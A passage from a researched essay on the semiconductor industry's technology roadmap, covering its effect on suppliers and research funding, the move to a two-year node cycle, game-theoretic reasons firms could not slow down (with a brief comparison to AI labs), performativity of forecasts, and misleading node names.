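Suppliers appear to have been among the heaviest users of the roadmap. Paolo Gargini, the Intel manager who chaired the roadmap committee, told Solid State Technology that the long-range projections had become important to equipment and materials makers, and to researchers working on the main obstacles. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan also singles out these suppliers. Suppliers helped write the roadmap too. They provided 20 percent of the 1,288 experts who worked on the 2005 edition, and a higher share in groups such as lithography, while chipmakers provided 53 percent overall.

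SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan and organised its programmes around the same technologies. The planners of the 1992 edition had concluded that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with factory processes. Partly as a result, SEMATECH's board ordered new work in these areas in 1993.

The roadmap influenced university research through funders. Khan (2017) reports in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, a history of the industry's research institutions, that the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the industry's own funder of university research, reorganised its research to match the chapters of the 1994 edition. The US government also used the roadmap to help set priorities for its spending on chip research. The same problem could therefore appear in an industry table, a university funding programme and a government budget.

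### Red entries and the search for a new insulator

A transistor's gate controls the current beneath it through a thin layer of insulator, which for decades was silicon dioxide. As transistors shrank, this layer had to become thinner too. Around 2000, Intel demonstrated an experimental transistor with an insulator only 0.8 nanometres thick, less than three layers of atoms. At that thickness, electrons pass through the insulator by a quantum effect called tunnelling, so the transistor wastes power even when it is off.

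High-k materials offered a solution. The dielectric constant, k, measures how well an insulator transmits the gate's electrical influence, which for a gate of a given area is proportional to k divided by the insulator's thickness. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. With a material of five times that value, a layer 4 nanometres thick could let the gate control the transistor as well as 0.8 nanometres of silicon dioxide would, with far less tunnelling.

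The 1997 roadmap warned that the limits of existing materials would block further shrinking at about 100 nanometres, a generation due in 2006. It called for "significantly new resources" for high-k insulators and the metal gates to go with them. Makers of measuring instruments would also need ways to measure films only a few atoms thick, and software developers would need models of how the new materials behaved. According to Khan, the 1998 edition listed tunnelling among the problems with no known solution.

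A red entry helped people argue for research funding. In his slides for a 2002 talk, *ITRS-2001 Overview*, the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng offered an alternative definition of a "red brick" as something that requires billions of dollars in research and development. In the late 1990s chipmakers, equipment makers and the federal government jointly set up a programme of university research centres to find "creative options" for keeping up with Moore's law. The Semiconductor Industry Association had already argued for extra spending on generations of 100 nanometres and below.

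Doering said in about 2001 that nobody yet knew whether any high-k material would be as reliable as silicon dioxide. But chipmakers adopted such materials during the 2000s, and transistors kept shrinking.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the roadmap. Researchers had understood the tunnelling problem since the 1970s, and every leading chipmaker would have run into it even without the roadmap. The roadmap probably helped mainly by giving a year when the problem would need a solution. Suppliers of chemicals or measuring instruments could then judge when they might have customers, and funders could see that waiting another five years would be too late.

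### Research that had no place in the tables

The main objection to the roadmap is that it drew researchers away from anything that did not fit it. Academics began citing the problems it listed when they applied for funding, and Khan concludes that this pulled university research towards the industry's most urgent short-term needs. The 1994 edition had at least encouraged work on new kinds of device, in a section called "Needs Not Addressed". The 1997 edition barely mentioned them, and acknowledged that most research money went to the two nearest generations of technology and that people working on distant ones had needed "determination and salesmanship abilities". The new university centres were meant to be more adventurous, but for much of the following decade their funding also stayed within conventional silicon technology. Khan writes that by 2017 the industry still had no successor to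 the silicon transistor.

The planners had tried to avoid this by specifying what a technology had to achieve and leaving the method open. They also stated that listing a possible solution did not mean endorsing it. Readers did not always follow the lists. SEMATECH's early planners had considered X-ray lithography for 350-nanometre chips, but in 1994 the industry chose to extend the ultraviolet light it already used. For details of 100 nanometres and below, the roadmap process encouraged competition among suppliers using X-rays, electron beams and extreme ultraviolet light.

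The roadmap also cannot be the only cause of the decline in long-range research. By Khan's own account, chipmakers were already cutting basic research in their central laboratories in the 1980s, before the first edition. The lack of a successor to the silicon transistor may mostly reflect how hard it is to find one.

Still, the roadmap probably made the problem worse. A professor with an idea for a better resist could point to a requirement in the tables and the year when companies would need it, while one who wanted to replace the transistor altogether had much less to cite. The editors began to cover alternatives to conventional silicon devices in 2001 and gave them a separate chapter in 2005, by which time university funders had been following the roadmap for about a decade.

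## Who set the pace, and why nobody could slow it

The first roadmaps allowed three years for each new generation of chips. In the mid-1990s the industry began releasing one about every two years. It kept that pace for more than a decade, although later editions of the roadmap repeatedly forecast a slowdown.

### From three years to two

The idea of a two-year cycle was older than the roadmap. The MicroTech 2000 workshop proposed two-year steps for the end of the decade in 1991. According to Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), SEMATECH took up the idea in 1992 under its new chief executive, William Spencer, with a long-range plan to cut the interval between its members' nodes from three years to two. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps still used three-year steps.

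| Node | MicroTech 2000 plan (1991) | Roadmap of 1994 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1996 | 1998 | 1997 |
| 180 nanometres | 1998 | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometres (120 in the 1991 plan) | 2000 | 2004 | 2001 |

The industry finished only about a year behind the 1991 plan, which many readers had doubted would be profitable, and up to three years ahead of the 1994 roadmap. The plans defined their dates slightly differently, so small differences mean little.

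The date of the change is disputed. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) reports that the industry's roadmaps at first dated it to 1995, but editions after 2004 dated it to 1998. Flamm sides with the economists Ana Aizcorbe, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who argue for the mid-1990s. The date matters because chip prices began to fall much faster after 1995. If the faster cycle started only in 1998, it cannot explain the first years of the faster decline.

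### What the faster cycle did to prices

Economists adjust chip prices for quality. If a processor costs the same as last year's but does twice as much, its quality-adjusted price has halved. Flamm calculated the average yearly change in these prices before and after 1995:

| Type of chip | 1991 to 1995 | 1995 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | fell 40.4% | fell 61.9% |
| DRAM, the main kind of computer memory | fell 7.8% | fell 53.5% |
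| Power transistors | fell 0.8% | fell 10.3% |
| Diodes and other simple parts | rose 4.3% | fell 9.0% |

At the earlier rate of price decline for microprocessors, computing power that cost $1,000 in 1991 would have cost about $127 in 1995. At the later rate, computing power that cost $1,000 in 1995 would have cost about $21 in 1999.

A faster cycle makes prices fall faster because each node halves the area of a transistor. The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly the same over the long run, since larger wafers offset the rising cost of processing each wafer. Each node therefore also halved the cost of making a transistor. That cost falls 21 percent a year if nodes come every three years and 29 percent if they come every two.

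Flamm estimated that about half of the fall in quality-adjusted microprocessor prices in the late 1990s came from cheaper manufacturing, and the rest from better designs and other factors. The faster cycle accounted for perhaps one sixth to one third of the manufacturing half, or about 8 to 17 percent of the total fall. A simple calculation also gives the one-third figure. Over six years, a two-year cycle halves the cost of a transistor three times and a three-year cycle halves it twice, so one halving in three comes from the extra speed.

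If those shares hold for 1995 to 1999, microprocessor prices would still have fallen by about 55 to 59 percent a year without the faster cycle. That is well above the 40.4 percent annual decline of the early 1990s, so most of the acceleration must have had other causes.

Competition is one likely cause. A chipmaker under pressure from rivals accepts a smaller profit margin, so its prices fall even if its technology stands still. Flamm's method would count that fall in the half that did not come from manufacturing, and Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel argue that changing margins may have mattered a good deal. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, had also suggested swings in demand and shorter product lives as causes, and expected all these effects to fade. The simple parts in the table support the view that such factors mattered. Makers of diodes and power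 transistors did not need the newest nodes, yet their prices also started to fall faster after 1995.

However, the estimate leaves out some benefits of the faster cycle. Smaller transistors can also switch faster, and Flamm's method does not credit this to manufacturing. Manufacturing also became more important after problems with power and heat slowed the growth in processor speeds in 2003 and 2004. Cheaper transistors then accounted for most of the remaining fall in prices.

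All these figures measure the effect of the faster cycle, whatever caused it. If competition would have produced a two-year cycle without the roadmap, the roadmap could have contributed close to nothing to the faster price declines. In 2004 Flamm thought it "far from clear" that American planning alone was responsible for the faster cycle, because Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers were putting US firms under growing pressure. By 2021 he had concluded that explicit coordination "apparently succeeded" in speeding it up.

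### Why the dates became minimums

At the symposium recorded by the National Research Council, the economist Dale Jorgenson asked why the roadmap had underestimated the industry's speed. Doering, who represented the United States on the international roadmap committee, replied that the two-year cycle had been "purely competitive". He added that the roadmap might even have encouraged it by putting "a stake in the ground" that people could try to pass.

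Suppose the roadmap gives 2001 as the date for a new node. A chipmaker that is ready in 2001 gains no advantage over its rivals. If it is ready in 2000, it can sell faster or cheaper chips for a year before they catch up. Every chipmaker knows this, and knows that its rivals do too, so each treats 2001 as the latest it can be ready without falling behind. The planners then update the table to match what the leaders have done, as they did for 180 nanometres in the 1997 edition, and firms try to beat the new date.

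A firm would want to be early only up to a point. The economist Noam (2006) pointed out in a newspaper column, *Moore's Law at risk from industry of delay*, that a company behind the common pace had to add engineers, money and partners, while one too far ahead might find no buyers. Doering thought two years was about the shortest time in which the industry could complete the research for a generation, and perhaps not quite enough to improve every part of the process equally.

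Firms missed the roadmap's dates for larger wafers, though they beat some of its other dates. The 1994 roadmap called for 300-millimetre wafers from the 180-nanometre generation, due in 2001, but chipmakers did not adopt them until the 130-nanometre generation, around 2002. At the symposium, David Mowery said that equipment makers had relied on the roadmap's timing for these wafers and paid to develop new machines too early. The industry expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre generation. Intel reached that generation in 2012 without them, and nobody had introduced them by 2020.

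The difference probably lies in what a firm could gain by moving alone. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the symposium that IBM had led one change of wafer size and Intel the next, but that the move to 300 millimetres cost far too much for any single company. Chipmakers therefore had reason to wait for one another on wafer size, whereas a firm could profit from being first with smaller transistors. Firms seem to treat published dates as a minimum pace only when they can gain from being early alone.

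### How much Intel controlled the pace

*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020), a history of Moore's law at the two companies where Moore worked, gives Intel a much larger part in setting the pace than Doering did. Intel could not keep up with Moore's law unless other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry. In this account, they also established the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of everyone's research. Lécuyer concludes that pursuing Moore's law and managing the roadmaps skilfully made Intel more competitive and helped it dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

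A fast pace could help a leading company by straining its smaller rivals, which have less revenue to cover the cost of developing each generation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation costs any company $1 billion to develop. On a three-year cycle, development takes 3.3 percent of yearly sales for a company that sells $10 billion of chips a year and 16.7 percent for one that sells $2 billion. On a two-year cycle, the shares rise to 5 and 25 percent.

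Intel had influence. Moore led the committee behind the first roadmap, and the Potomac Institute's *Hardware Security Symposium Series* (2016) records that Gargini, who worked at Intel until 2012, had chaired the international roadmap since 1998. The American trade association also kept its leading role when the roadmap became international. Scalise recalled that the founders had rejected a structure like the United Nations', with a new leader every year, despite some resistance.

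But Intel was behind when the roadmap began. Flamm compared when Intel and the makers of memory chips first used each node, and found that Intel was two years behind in 1989, three in 1991 and one in 1995, and drew level only in 1997. To catch up, Intel adopted a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three. Lécuyer's account of Intel setting the pace for others therefore fits the years after 1997 better.

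It is harder to tell whether the roadmap's pace hurt weaker firms. Scalise said in about 2001 that only a few traditional chipmakers could still afford new factories, and that more could have five years earlier. Competition without a roadmap might have had the same effect. The roadmap also helped some newcomers. Equipment makers had begun to sell complete production modules to foundries (companies that make chips designed by others) as well as to established chipmakers, which Scalise attributed largely to planning by SEMATECH and the roadmap groups. With these modules, foundries could spend a smaller share of their sales on research than the established firms did.

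Flamm describes the roadmap as more cooperative. He says chipmakers and suppliers around the world supported it because they believed close coordination had sped up innovation. At the symposium, he called the chip industry the first competitive industry he knew of that collaborated on technology investment alone, without organising as a cartel. Flamm was partly an insider, as one of the officials who devised the US policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers and interviews with former Intel managers, which could make Intel look more central than it was.

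Separating the period before 1997 from the period after it makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. SEMATECH chose the goal of a two-year cycle while Intel was still catching up. Competition then gave firms a reason to pursue that goal, and Intel probably had the most influence over the pace once it reached the front. Even then, Intel's influence over the published roadmap did not let it control the industry, because chipmakers ignored the roadmap whenever it forecast a slower pace.

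### Forecasts of a slower cycle

After the 1994 planners failed to agree on a rule for slowing down, later editions of the roadmap put a slower pace in their tables. The 1999 edition called for a return to a longer cycle, but chipmakers introduced the 130-nanometre node in 2001, two years after 180 nanometres. The 2000 edition kept the two-year cycle until 2005, then returned to three years. In 2009 Flamm reported that nodes were still arriving every two years, while recent roadmaps showed a three-year cycle starting some years ahead.

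Some of these entries may have been honest forecasts by engineers who expected the work to get harder. But there were also repeated calls to slow down so that firms could make more money. Research and new factories cost so much that an extra year would have helped, since a generation that stays at the leading edge for three years instead of two has 50% more time to earn back its cost.

Nobody acted on these calls. Flamm's explanation is that a company gains no competitive advantage by slowing down if the whole industry slows too, and may lose a great deal if its rivals don't. Flamm also suggests that even before the roadmap, firms followed Moore's law because they expected their rivals to, and not necessarily because that pace was the most profitable.

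### The risk of slowing down alone

The games used earlier for AI labs make Flamm's explanation more exact. Suppose two chipmakers each earn 2 if both stay on the fast cycle, and a firm that slows down alone earns 0. If both slow down, each saves s on research and factories and earns 2 + s. A firm that stays fast while its rival slows gains g from its lead and earns 2 + g.

If a firm thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected payoff is p(2 + s) from slowing down and 2 + pg from staying fast. Slowing down is better only if p(2 + s − g) is more than 2.

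Whether a firm should slow down depends on whether the savings from a matched slowdown (s) are larger than the gain from a lead (g). If s is 2 and g is 1, the payoffs match those of the assurance game between the two labs, and a firm should slow down if the probability that its rivals will too (p) is above two thirds. If s exceeds g by only 0.5, p has to be above 0.8. If g is larger than s, no probability is high enough, and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a matched slowdown saves nothing, a firm has no reason to slow down even if it trusts its rivals completely.

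Flamm's account does not settle which of these games the chipmakers were playing. Flamm writes that it is hard for a firm to slow down as long as there is a "decent probability" that its rivals will not. That suggests an assurance game, since in a prisoner's dilemma a firm would keep going whatever it expected its rivals to do. But firms had spent years trying to beat the published dates, so they presumably thought a lead was worth a lot. A prisoner's dilemma therefore seems more likely, at least for the strongest firms.

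If AI labs slowed down together, the benefits could include a lower risk of disaster, which chipmakers did not have to consider. A lab that takes this risk seriously might therefore be in an assurance game, whereas a chipmaker was in a prisoner's dilemma. The lab would still need to be confident that its rivals would slow down too.

That confidence would have been hard to reach in the chip industry. International SEMATECH had 13 member companies in 2002, and some of their competitors were not members. If one fast rival is enough to spoil a slowdown, then by the calculation used earlier for five AI labs, a member had to think each of the other 12 firms was about 97 percent likely to slow down.

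Printing a slower date in the roadmap did little to slow chipmakers down. Unlike the chipmaker and the supplier in the date game, a chipmaker that expected its rivals to wait three years could gain by taking two. It would also have wanted its rivals to believe the slower date, so its support for that date in a committee revealed little about its own plans.

Chipmakers competed with each other in every generation, and repeated interaction can make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. They could inspect each other's finished chips, but a firm that had slowed down might not have learned that a rival had stayed fast until the rival's chips went on sale. By Doering's estimate, the slower firm would then have needed about two years to develop a new generation of its own. The rival could therefore expect to keep its lead for most of a generation, which made cheating on a slowdown more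 attractive.

The 1999 edition of the roadmap called for a slower cycle, but the two-year cycle lasted until 2014, when the industry reached the 14-nanometre node.

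## Two meanings of "performative": self-fulfilling and for show

Chipmakers ignored the slower dates in their own roadmap. Yet people in the industry have often described the roadmap, and Moore's law before it, as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sociologists call such a statement performative. In everyday speech the word means almost the opposite. A company's promise is performative in this sense if the company keeps it up for an audience after it has stopped acting on it. The roadmap may have been performative in both senses, at different times.

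### From naming a ship to pricing an option

The philosopher J. L. Austin coined the term "performative" for utterances that do something instead of reporting something. A person who says "I apologise" has apologised, and a person who says "I name this ship the Queen Elizabeth" has named it.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a statement about the future that brings about what it describes. If enough depositors fear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Merton had in mind beliefs that start out false or at least arbitrary.

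MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, brought these ideas to finance. In 1973 economists published a model for pricing options, which are contracts that give their holder the right to buy or sell something at a set price. The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. To study whether traders' use of the model had changed the market, MacKenzie distinguished four grades of performativity. All four also apply to chipmaking:

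| Grade | Definition | Example from chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | People in the economy use a piece of economics, such as a model | Intel's managers checked spending requests against dates the company shared with suppliers |
| Effective | Using it makes a difference to what happens | Equipment makers relied on the roadmap's date for larger wafers and developed machines too early |
| Barnesian | Using it makes the economy more like the model | Suppliers have their parts ready in the same year because they all expected that year |
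| Counterperformative | Using it makes the economy less like the model | Firms treat a published date as one to beat, so the technology arrives early |

Every effective use is also a generic one, and Barnesian and counterperformative uses are opposite kinds of effective use. Barnesian uses are named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who emphasised that many social facts depend on people's belief in them. For example, a metal disc is money if people treat it as money.

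Only some statements can become true because people act on them. If an algebra mistake had doubled the prices from the options formula, traders who relied on the formula would have lost money and soon stopped using it. A model can also have an effect without everyone believing it, because an organisation can build it into its procedures, as Intel did with the shared dates.

Sociologists who study expectations about technology describe a similar process. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip showed how a promise can turn into a requirement, because researchers who fall short of what others have come to expect must justify themselves. Mads Borup and colleagues added that expectations attract money and help organisations divide up work among themselves. The roadmap's red entries had some of these effects when researchers cited them in funding applications.

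A statement kept up for show is hard to place among the four grades. The nearest is MacKenzie's "empty gloss", where people use a piece of economics but the outcome would have been much the same without it. However, a statement for show can still affect its audience. For example, an investor may buy a company's shares because of a published target that none of its engineers are working towards.

### The changing wording of Moore's law

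Khan reports that several scholars regard Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry and its institutions worked to keep up with it. Tuomi rejects this view in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that the law never drove the industry or described it accurately, and that it seemed accurate only because people kept changing what it meant.

In 1965 Moore estimated that the chip with the lowest cost per component had about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, and he expected it to have 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he plotted the most complex chips instead. His newest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits, but his calculations treated it as having about 64,000 components. Intel sold this chip for only a few months.

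Two years later Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, published the same graph for a wider audience. He did not explain that Moore had included only chips near the limit of what was possible, or that no chip from between 1965 and 1968 had qualified. Readers saw what looked like unbroken growth since 1959.

In the 1980s people began to quote a doubling every 18 months, a figure Moore denied having given. The 2001 roadmap defined Moore's law by that figure, even though, according to Tuomi, its near-term forecasts for processors were based on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives about a hundredfold increase, while doubling every three years gives a tenfold one.

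The number of transistors on Intel's own processors did not grow at a steady rate. It doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971, about every 33 months after Intel introduced the 80386, and only about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

Transistor counts rule out the 18-month version of Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, so doubling every 18 months would have given about 1.5 billion by 2000. The Pentium 4, released that year, had 42 million. Doubling every two years, the pace Moore gave in 1975, would have given about 52 million. The close match is partly luck, because chipmakers had recently begun to put large amounts of memory on the processor chip, which raised the count quickly. But an estimate only about a quarter too high after 29 years is much better than Tuomi's verdict suggests.

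Anyone who draws the curve can also choose which date to give a chip. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976 but, judging by its shipments, may not have reached its lowest cost until about 1983. Because the choice of date is so flexible, a forecast can seem to have come true even if nobody acted on it.

Tuomi attributes the chip industry's rapid progress mainly to outside demand. Calculators, larger computers, personal computers and the Internet each gave chipmakers a new market when they needed one, and more demanding software led people to replace their computers. Competition is another possible cause. Around 1980, most American makers of 64-kilobit memory chips fell behind schedule while trying new manufacturing methods, and Japanese firms beat them to market by almost two years. In earlier years the whole generation of chips might have arrived late, but now a firm that was late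 lost its customers. This competitive pressure existed more than a decade before the first national roadmap.

Yet the same article describes a self-fulfilling forecast. In the early 1960s Noyce, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to fall quickly. Low prices bring in more orders, and a factory that makes more chips can usually make each one more cheaply. Tuomi writes that the rest of the industry adopted this approach and was "continuously falling forward" in the hope that Moore's law would hold. So the expectation of cheaper chips was helping to make them cheaper before Moore published his forecast. The evidence against Moore's law mostly concerns its exact rate and doesn't refute this mechanism.

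### Telling a cause from a description

Showing that a roadmap was self-fulfilling requires evidence that people acted on it and that their actions changed the outcome. An eclipse, by contrast, arrives on the predicted day whether or not anyone has read the prediction.

MacKenzie suggests comparing conditions before and after people adopt a model. A shift in conditions towards the model is consistent with Barnesian performativity, although something else may have caused it. The roadmap does badly on this test, because the industry moved to a two-year cycle while its tables still allowed three years per cycle.

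The result depends partly on what counts as the start of production. For the editors of the 2003 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, production began when a company was shipping more than 10,000 chips a month that customers had approved, provided that a second company followed within three months. By this standard, memory makers' data put the start of production a year later than the industry had been assuming:

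| Node | 1994 roadmap | Usual date | Date by the 2003 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometres | 1998 | 1997 | 1998 |
| 180 nanometres | 2001 | 1999 | 2000 |
| 130 nanometres | 2004 | 2001 | 2002 |

The 1994 roadmap was therefore exactly right about the 250-nanometre node by the stricter standard. But the gap between nodes is two years by either standard, so the forecast of a three-year cycle was wrong.

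A better test is a date that planners chose in order to change behaviour, such as one in the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005). It gave 2012 as the year when factories would begin volume production on 450-millimetre wafers. Its editors took the date from an economic model and explained that it was less a forecast than a way to focus the working groups on the technical problems. The larger wafers did not arrive around 2012, so publishing the date was not enough to bring them about.

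The editors described both Barnesian and counterperformative effects. In 2003 they wrote that companies often tried to reach the roadmap's figures ahead of schedule, which quickly made parts of it obsolete. Two years later they accepted "to a certain extent" that the roadmap was a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies had used it to compare themselves with one another and because it had spurred research. Both statements can be true if the roadmap was self-fulfilling about what the industry would build next and counterperformative about when.

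The size of each step is the part of the roadmap most likely to have come true because people expected it. No law of physics requires a 130-nanometre generation to follow a 180-nanometre one. Suppliers could have prepared for 150 nanometres, but they needed to agree on a number, and the roadmap gave them one. According to the ITRS editors, memory makers had already kept to the 0.7 ratio since the mid-1970s, so the roadmap probably spread an existing convention to more firms and made it easier to plan around.

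### Clock speeds and heat

A processor's clock sets how fast its circuits work, so for years a faster clock was an easy way to make a faster computer. The roadmap's editors expected this to continue. Slides by Kahng (2002) reproduce the 2001 forecast of 28.8 gigahertz (GHz), or 28.8 billion cycles a second, for 2016. In 2003 the editors raised the 2016 figure to 39.7 GHz and forecast 53.2 GHz for 2018, almost 18 times the speed they listed for 2003.

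Clock speeds levelled off instead. Khan describes how circuit designers ran into limits on power, because all the power a chip uses turns into heat that has to be removed. In mid-2004 Intel cancelled planned upgrades to its desktop processors and began moving to chips with several processing units, called cores, that work side by side. The fastest mainstream processors of 2018 reached about 5 GHz, less than a tenth of the forecast.

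The 2003 tables already contained signs of the problem. These are the entries for high-performance chips:

| | 2003 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 2,976 megahertz | 12,369 megahertz | 4.2 times |
| Supply voltage | 1.2 volts | 1.0 volt | 0.83 times |
| Maximum power | 149 watts | 210 watts | 1.4 times |

The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the capacitance (the charge the circuits store per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. The changes in clock speed and voltage alone multiply the power by 4.2 × 0.83², or about 2.9.

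The capacitance would have risen too. In the tables, the width of the chip's features halves between 2003 and 2009, so four times as many transistors fit on a chip of the same size. If each has about half the capacitance of an older one, the total doubles. Switching power would then be about 5.8 times as high, while the power limit in the tables rose to only 1.4 times its 2003 level. Designers would have had to cut switching power to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, for instance by keeping more of the chip idle. This rough estimate leaves out the current that leaks through transistors when they are off, which was also growing.

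The editors knew that power consumption was rising and listed faster clocks among the causes. But they based their speed forecast on how fast a transistor could switch, and a transistor that can switch 53 billion times a second is of little use if the chip overheats.

Khan also compared successive roadmaps with the processors that companies later made. Transistor gates shortened sooner than the roadmaps projected, while clock speeds levelled off much earlier than projected. The same industry published both forecasts for the same readers, so shared belief cannot explain why the gate-length forecast was met and the clock-speed forecast was not.

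The difference was probably what coordination could achieve. Lens makers, resist makers and mask makers can produce narrower lines if they all work towards the same date. But no supplier had a part that would let a chip run at 50 GHz without overheating, so agreeing on a date did not help. A chipmaker that followed the forecast anyway would soon have had to stop, like a trader using a faulty options formula.

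Chipmakers could also turn to multi-core chips, which let them keep selling better products without raising clock speeds. Much of the burden fell on programmers, because a program benefits from several cores only if it can divide its work among them. Khan notes that few programmers knew how to write such programs well.

### Node names without a length

A chipmaker could not give a processor a faster clock by announcing one. It could, however, give a manufacturing process a smaller name.

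The roadmap's editors originally tied each node to the half-pitch, which anyone with a good microscope could measure. The half-pitch is half the distance from one wire to the next in the most tightly packed wiring on any product, which for many years was in memory chips.

By 2003 companies making processors and other logic chips were announcing "90-nanometre" manufacturing, although the half-pitch of their wiring was 110 to 120 nanometres. The roadmap's editors asked leading manufacturers and learned that the figure was an average of the half-pitch and the length of the transistor gate as the factory first prints it. The 2003 tables gave these as 120 and 65 nanometres, which average 92.5. The name was still based on measured lengths, but no part of the chip had to be 90 nanometres wide.

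The editors responded by using "hp90" for the generation in which the tightest half-pitch in the industry was 90 nanometres, so that readers would not confuse it with a company's own "90-nanometre" process. But some regions kept the right to use an older series of node numbers, which ran about a year ahead of the new one, so the roadmap ended up with two sets of numbers.

In 2005 the ITRS editors gave up the term "technology node" and decided to report each length separately. They complained that companies were using press releases to report faster progress between nodes, often without defining their criteria. They also thought a single number could no longer represent the industry, because processors and flash memory were catching up with ordinary memory chips and in some cases had overtaken them. For 2007 they expected a half-pitch of 65 nanometres in ordinary memory, 68 in processors and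 57 in flash memory. They expected the gate of a processor's transistors to be 42 nanometres long when printed and 25 when finished. A company could therefore have defended almost any node name between 25 and 68 nanometres by choosing what to measure.

Companies kept using node names, and by the late 2010s names such as "7-nanometre" did not match any length on the chip. In 2017 Intel proposed that chipmakers publish how many transistors they fit into a square millimetre of logic circuits. In 2020 university and industry researchers proposed using three densities, for logic, memory and the connections between them. These measures are harder to manipulate than a name, though a company can still choose a flattering circuit to count.

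The later node names are performative in Austin's original sense. A company that calls its process "7-nanometre" is naming it, much as someone names a ship, so a measurement cannot prove the name false. The names are also partly for show, because a smaller number suggests progress to customers and investors who cannot inspect the chip. Chip designers still use the names to identify which of a manufacturer's processes a design is for, though any distinct label would serve that purpose.

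### When the roadmap's role changed

These cases suggest a rough timeline:

| Period | Main role of the shared forecasts | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | A planning tool for some companies and research groups | Good evidence that the plans existed, but little about their effect |
| 1992 to the early 2000s | Self-fulfilling across the industry about which technology came next, but not about when | Strong evidence that firms and funders used the roadmap, moderate evidence that it changed what they built, and weak evidence that it set the pace |
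| From the mid-2000s | Still a planning tool, but partly for show | Strong evidence about node names, but weak evidence about the rest |

Moore later doubted that anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Organised planning came in the following years. Khan describes ten-year goals set in 1984 by the Semiconductor Research Corporation, the industry's funder of university research. The goals were 0.25-micrometre lines and 256-megabit memory chips by 1994, but in 1994 the national roadmap listed exactly this combination for 1998. The comparison is loose, because research goals do not have to mean factory production. Still, these goals do not seem to have been self-fulfilling on schedule.

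From 1992 the forecasts reached many more organisations, which built them into budgets, research programmes and supply plans. It is therefore reasonable to call the roadmap self-fulfilling in the 1990s, not just accurate or popular. The weak point of this argument is still the lack of a comparison with an industry that had no roadmap.

The change in the mid-2000s was more gradual than it looks in the table. In 2005 the ITRS editors reported that surveys had found memory makers on a two-year cycle from 1998 to 2004, but they put nearly all later generations, up to 2020, on a three-year cycle. A company that planned by the ITRS tables alone would have fallen behind, so the leading firms must have been using other dates. But the editors may have meant the three-year cycle as an honest forecast.

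Participation also suggests that the roadmap was more than show. The 2005 edition had 27 percent more contributors than the 2003 edition, and it seems unlikely that so many companies would have lent their engineers to a document they considered useless. The pretence was mostly in the companies' announcements, and the roadmap's editors had tried to correct it. Finding out how far the tables themselves had stopped guiding companies' decisions would require comparing them with the internal schedules of several chipmakers and suppliers from those years.

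## Why the chip industry gave the roadmap up

The roadmap's sponsors dropped it between 2013 and 2016. Chips were still getting denser, and chipmakers still relied on outside suppliers for their machines and materials.

### The sponsors leave

SEMATECH and the Semiconductor Research Corporation left first. According to Khan, neither supported the roadmap after its 2013 edition, and SEMATECH soon ceased to exist as a separate organisation.

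The remaining organisers then changed the roadmap's starting point. Earlier editions had started from the manufacturing problems blocking smaller transistors, whereas "ITRS 2.0" started from whole systems, such as data centres and phones, and worked back to the chips they would need. Semiconductor Digest reports that seven "focus teams" replaced the 17 international working groups in 2015. In *New roadmap, new strategy*, the trade editor Pete Singer saw this change as an early sign of the roadmap's end.

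In 2016 the Semiconductor Industry Association told participants that it would not pay for any more roadmaps. In a public statement quoted by HPCwire, it blamed "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges", which could describe almost any year in the industry's history. *Transistors Will Stop Shrinking in 2021* (Courtland, 2016) reports that the association gave two more specific reasons: fewer companies were taking part, and it wanted to pursue other projects. On 4 May the IEEE announced the successor, the IRDS, again led by Paolo Gargini. The last ITRS report came out in July after many delays.

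That report forecast that shrinking transistors would stop being economical after 2021. It also forecast that chipmakers would keep packing more transistors into each chip by standing them upright and stacking them in layers. That would take new materials and machines, so suppliers would still need to know what to build and when. The reasons for the roadmap's end are therefore more likely to lie with the companies that had used it than with a lack of things to plan.

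### Fewer firms at the leading edge

Two counts show that the number of companies with their own factories at the leading edge fell by more than 70 percent between 2001 and the mid-2010s. VLSI Research, a market research firm cited by Khan, counted 29 in 2001 and 8 in 2015. SemiWiki, a trade website, counted 19 in 2001 and 4 in 2016: Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. Neither source explains why the counts differ. All four companies on SemiWiki's list make logic chips, so its count probably leaves out firms that make only memory, such as Micron and SK Hynix.

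The chip industry gave the roadmap up mainly because factories became so expensive. Gargini (2023) recalls in *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* that a fully equipped plant cost $600 million to $800 million in the 1990s. A company with sales of about $1 billion a year could afford one by fitting it out over five or six years. By 2002 or 2003, a plant for the new 300-millimetre wafers cost well over $2 billion. Many companies of this size kept designing chips but paid foundries to make them.

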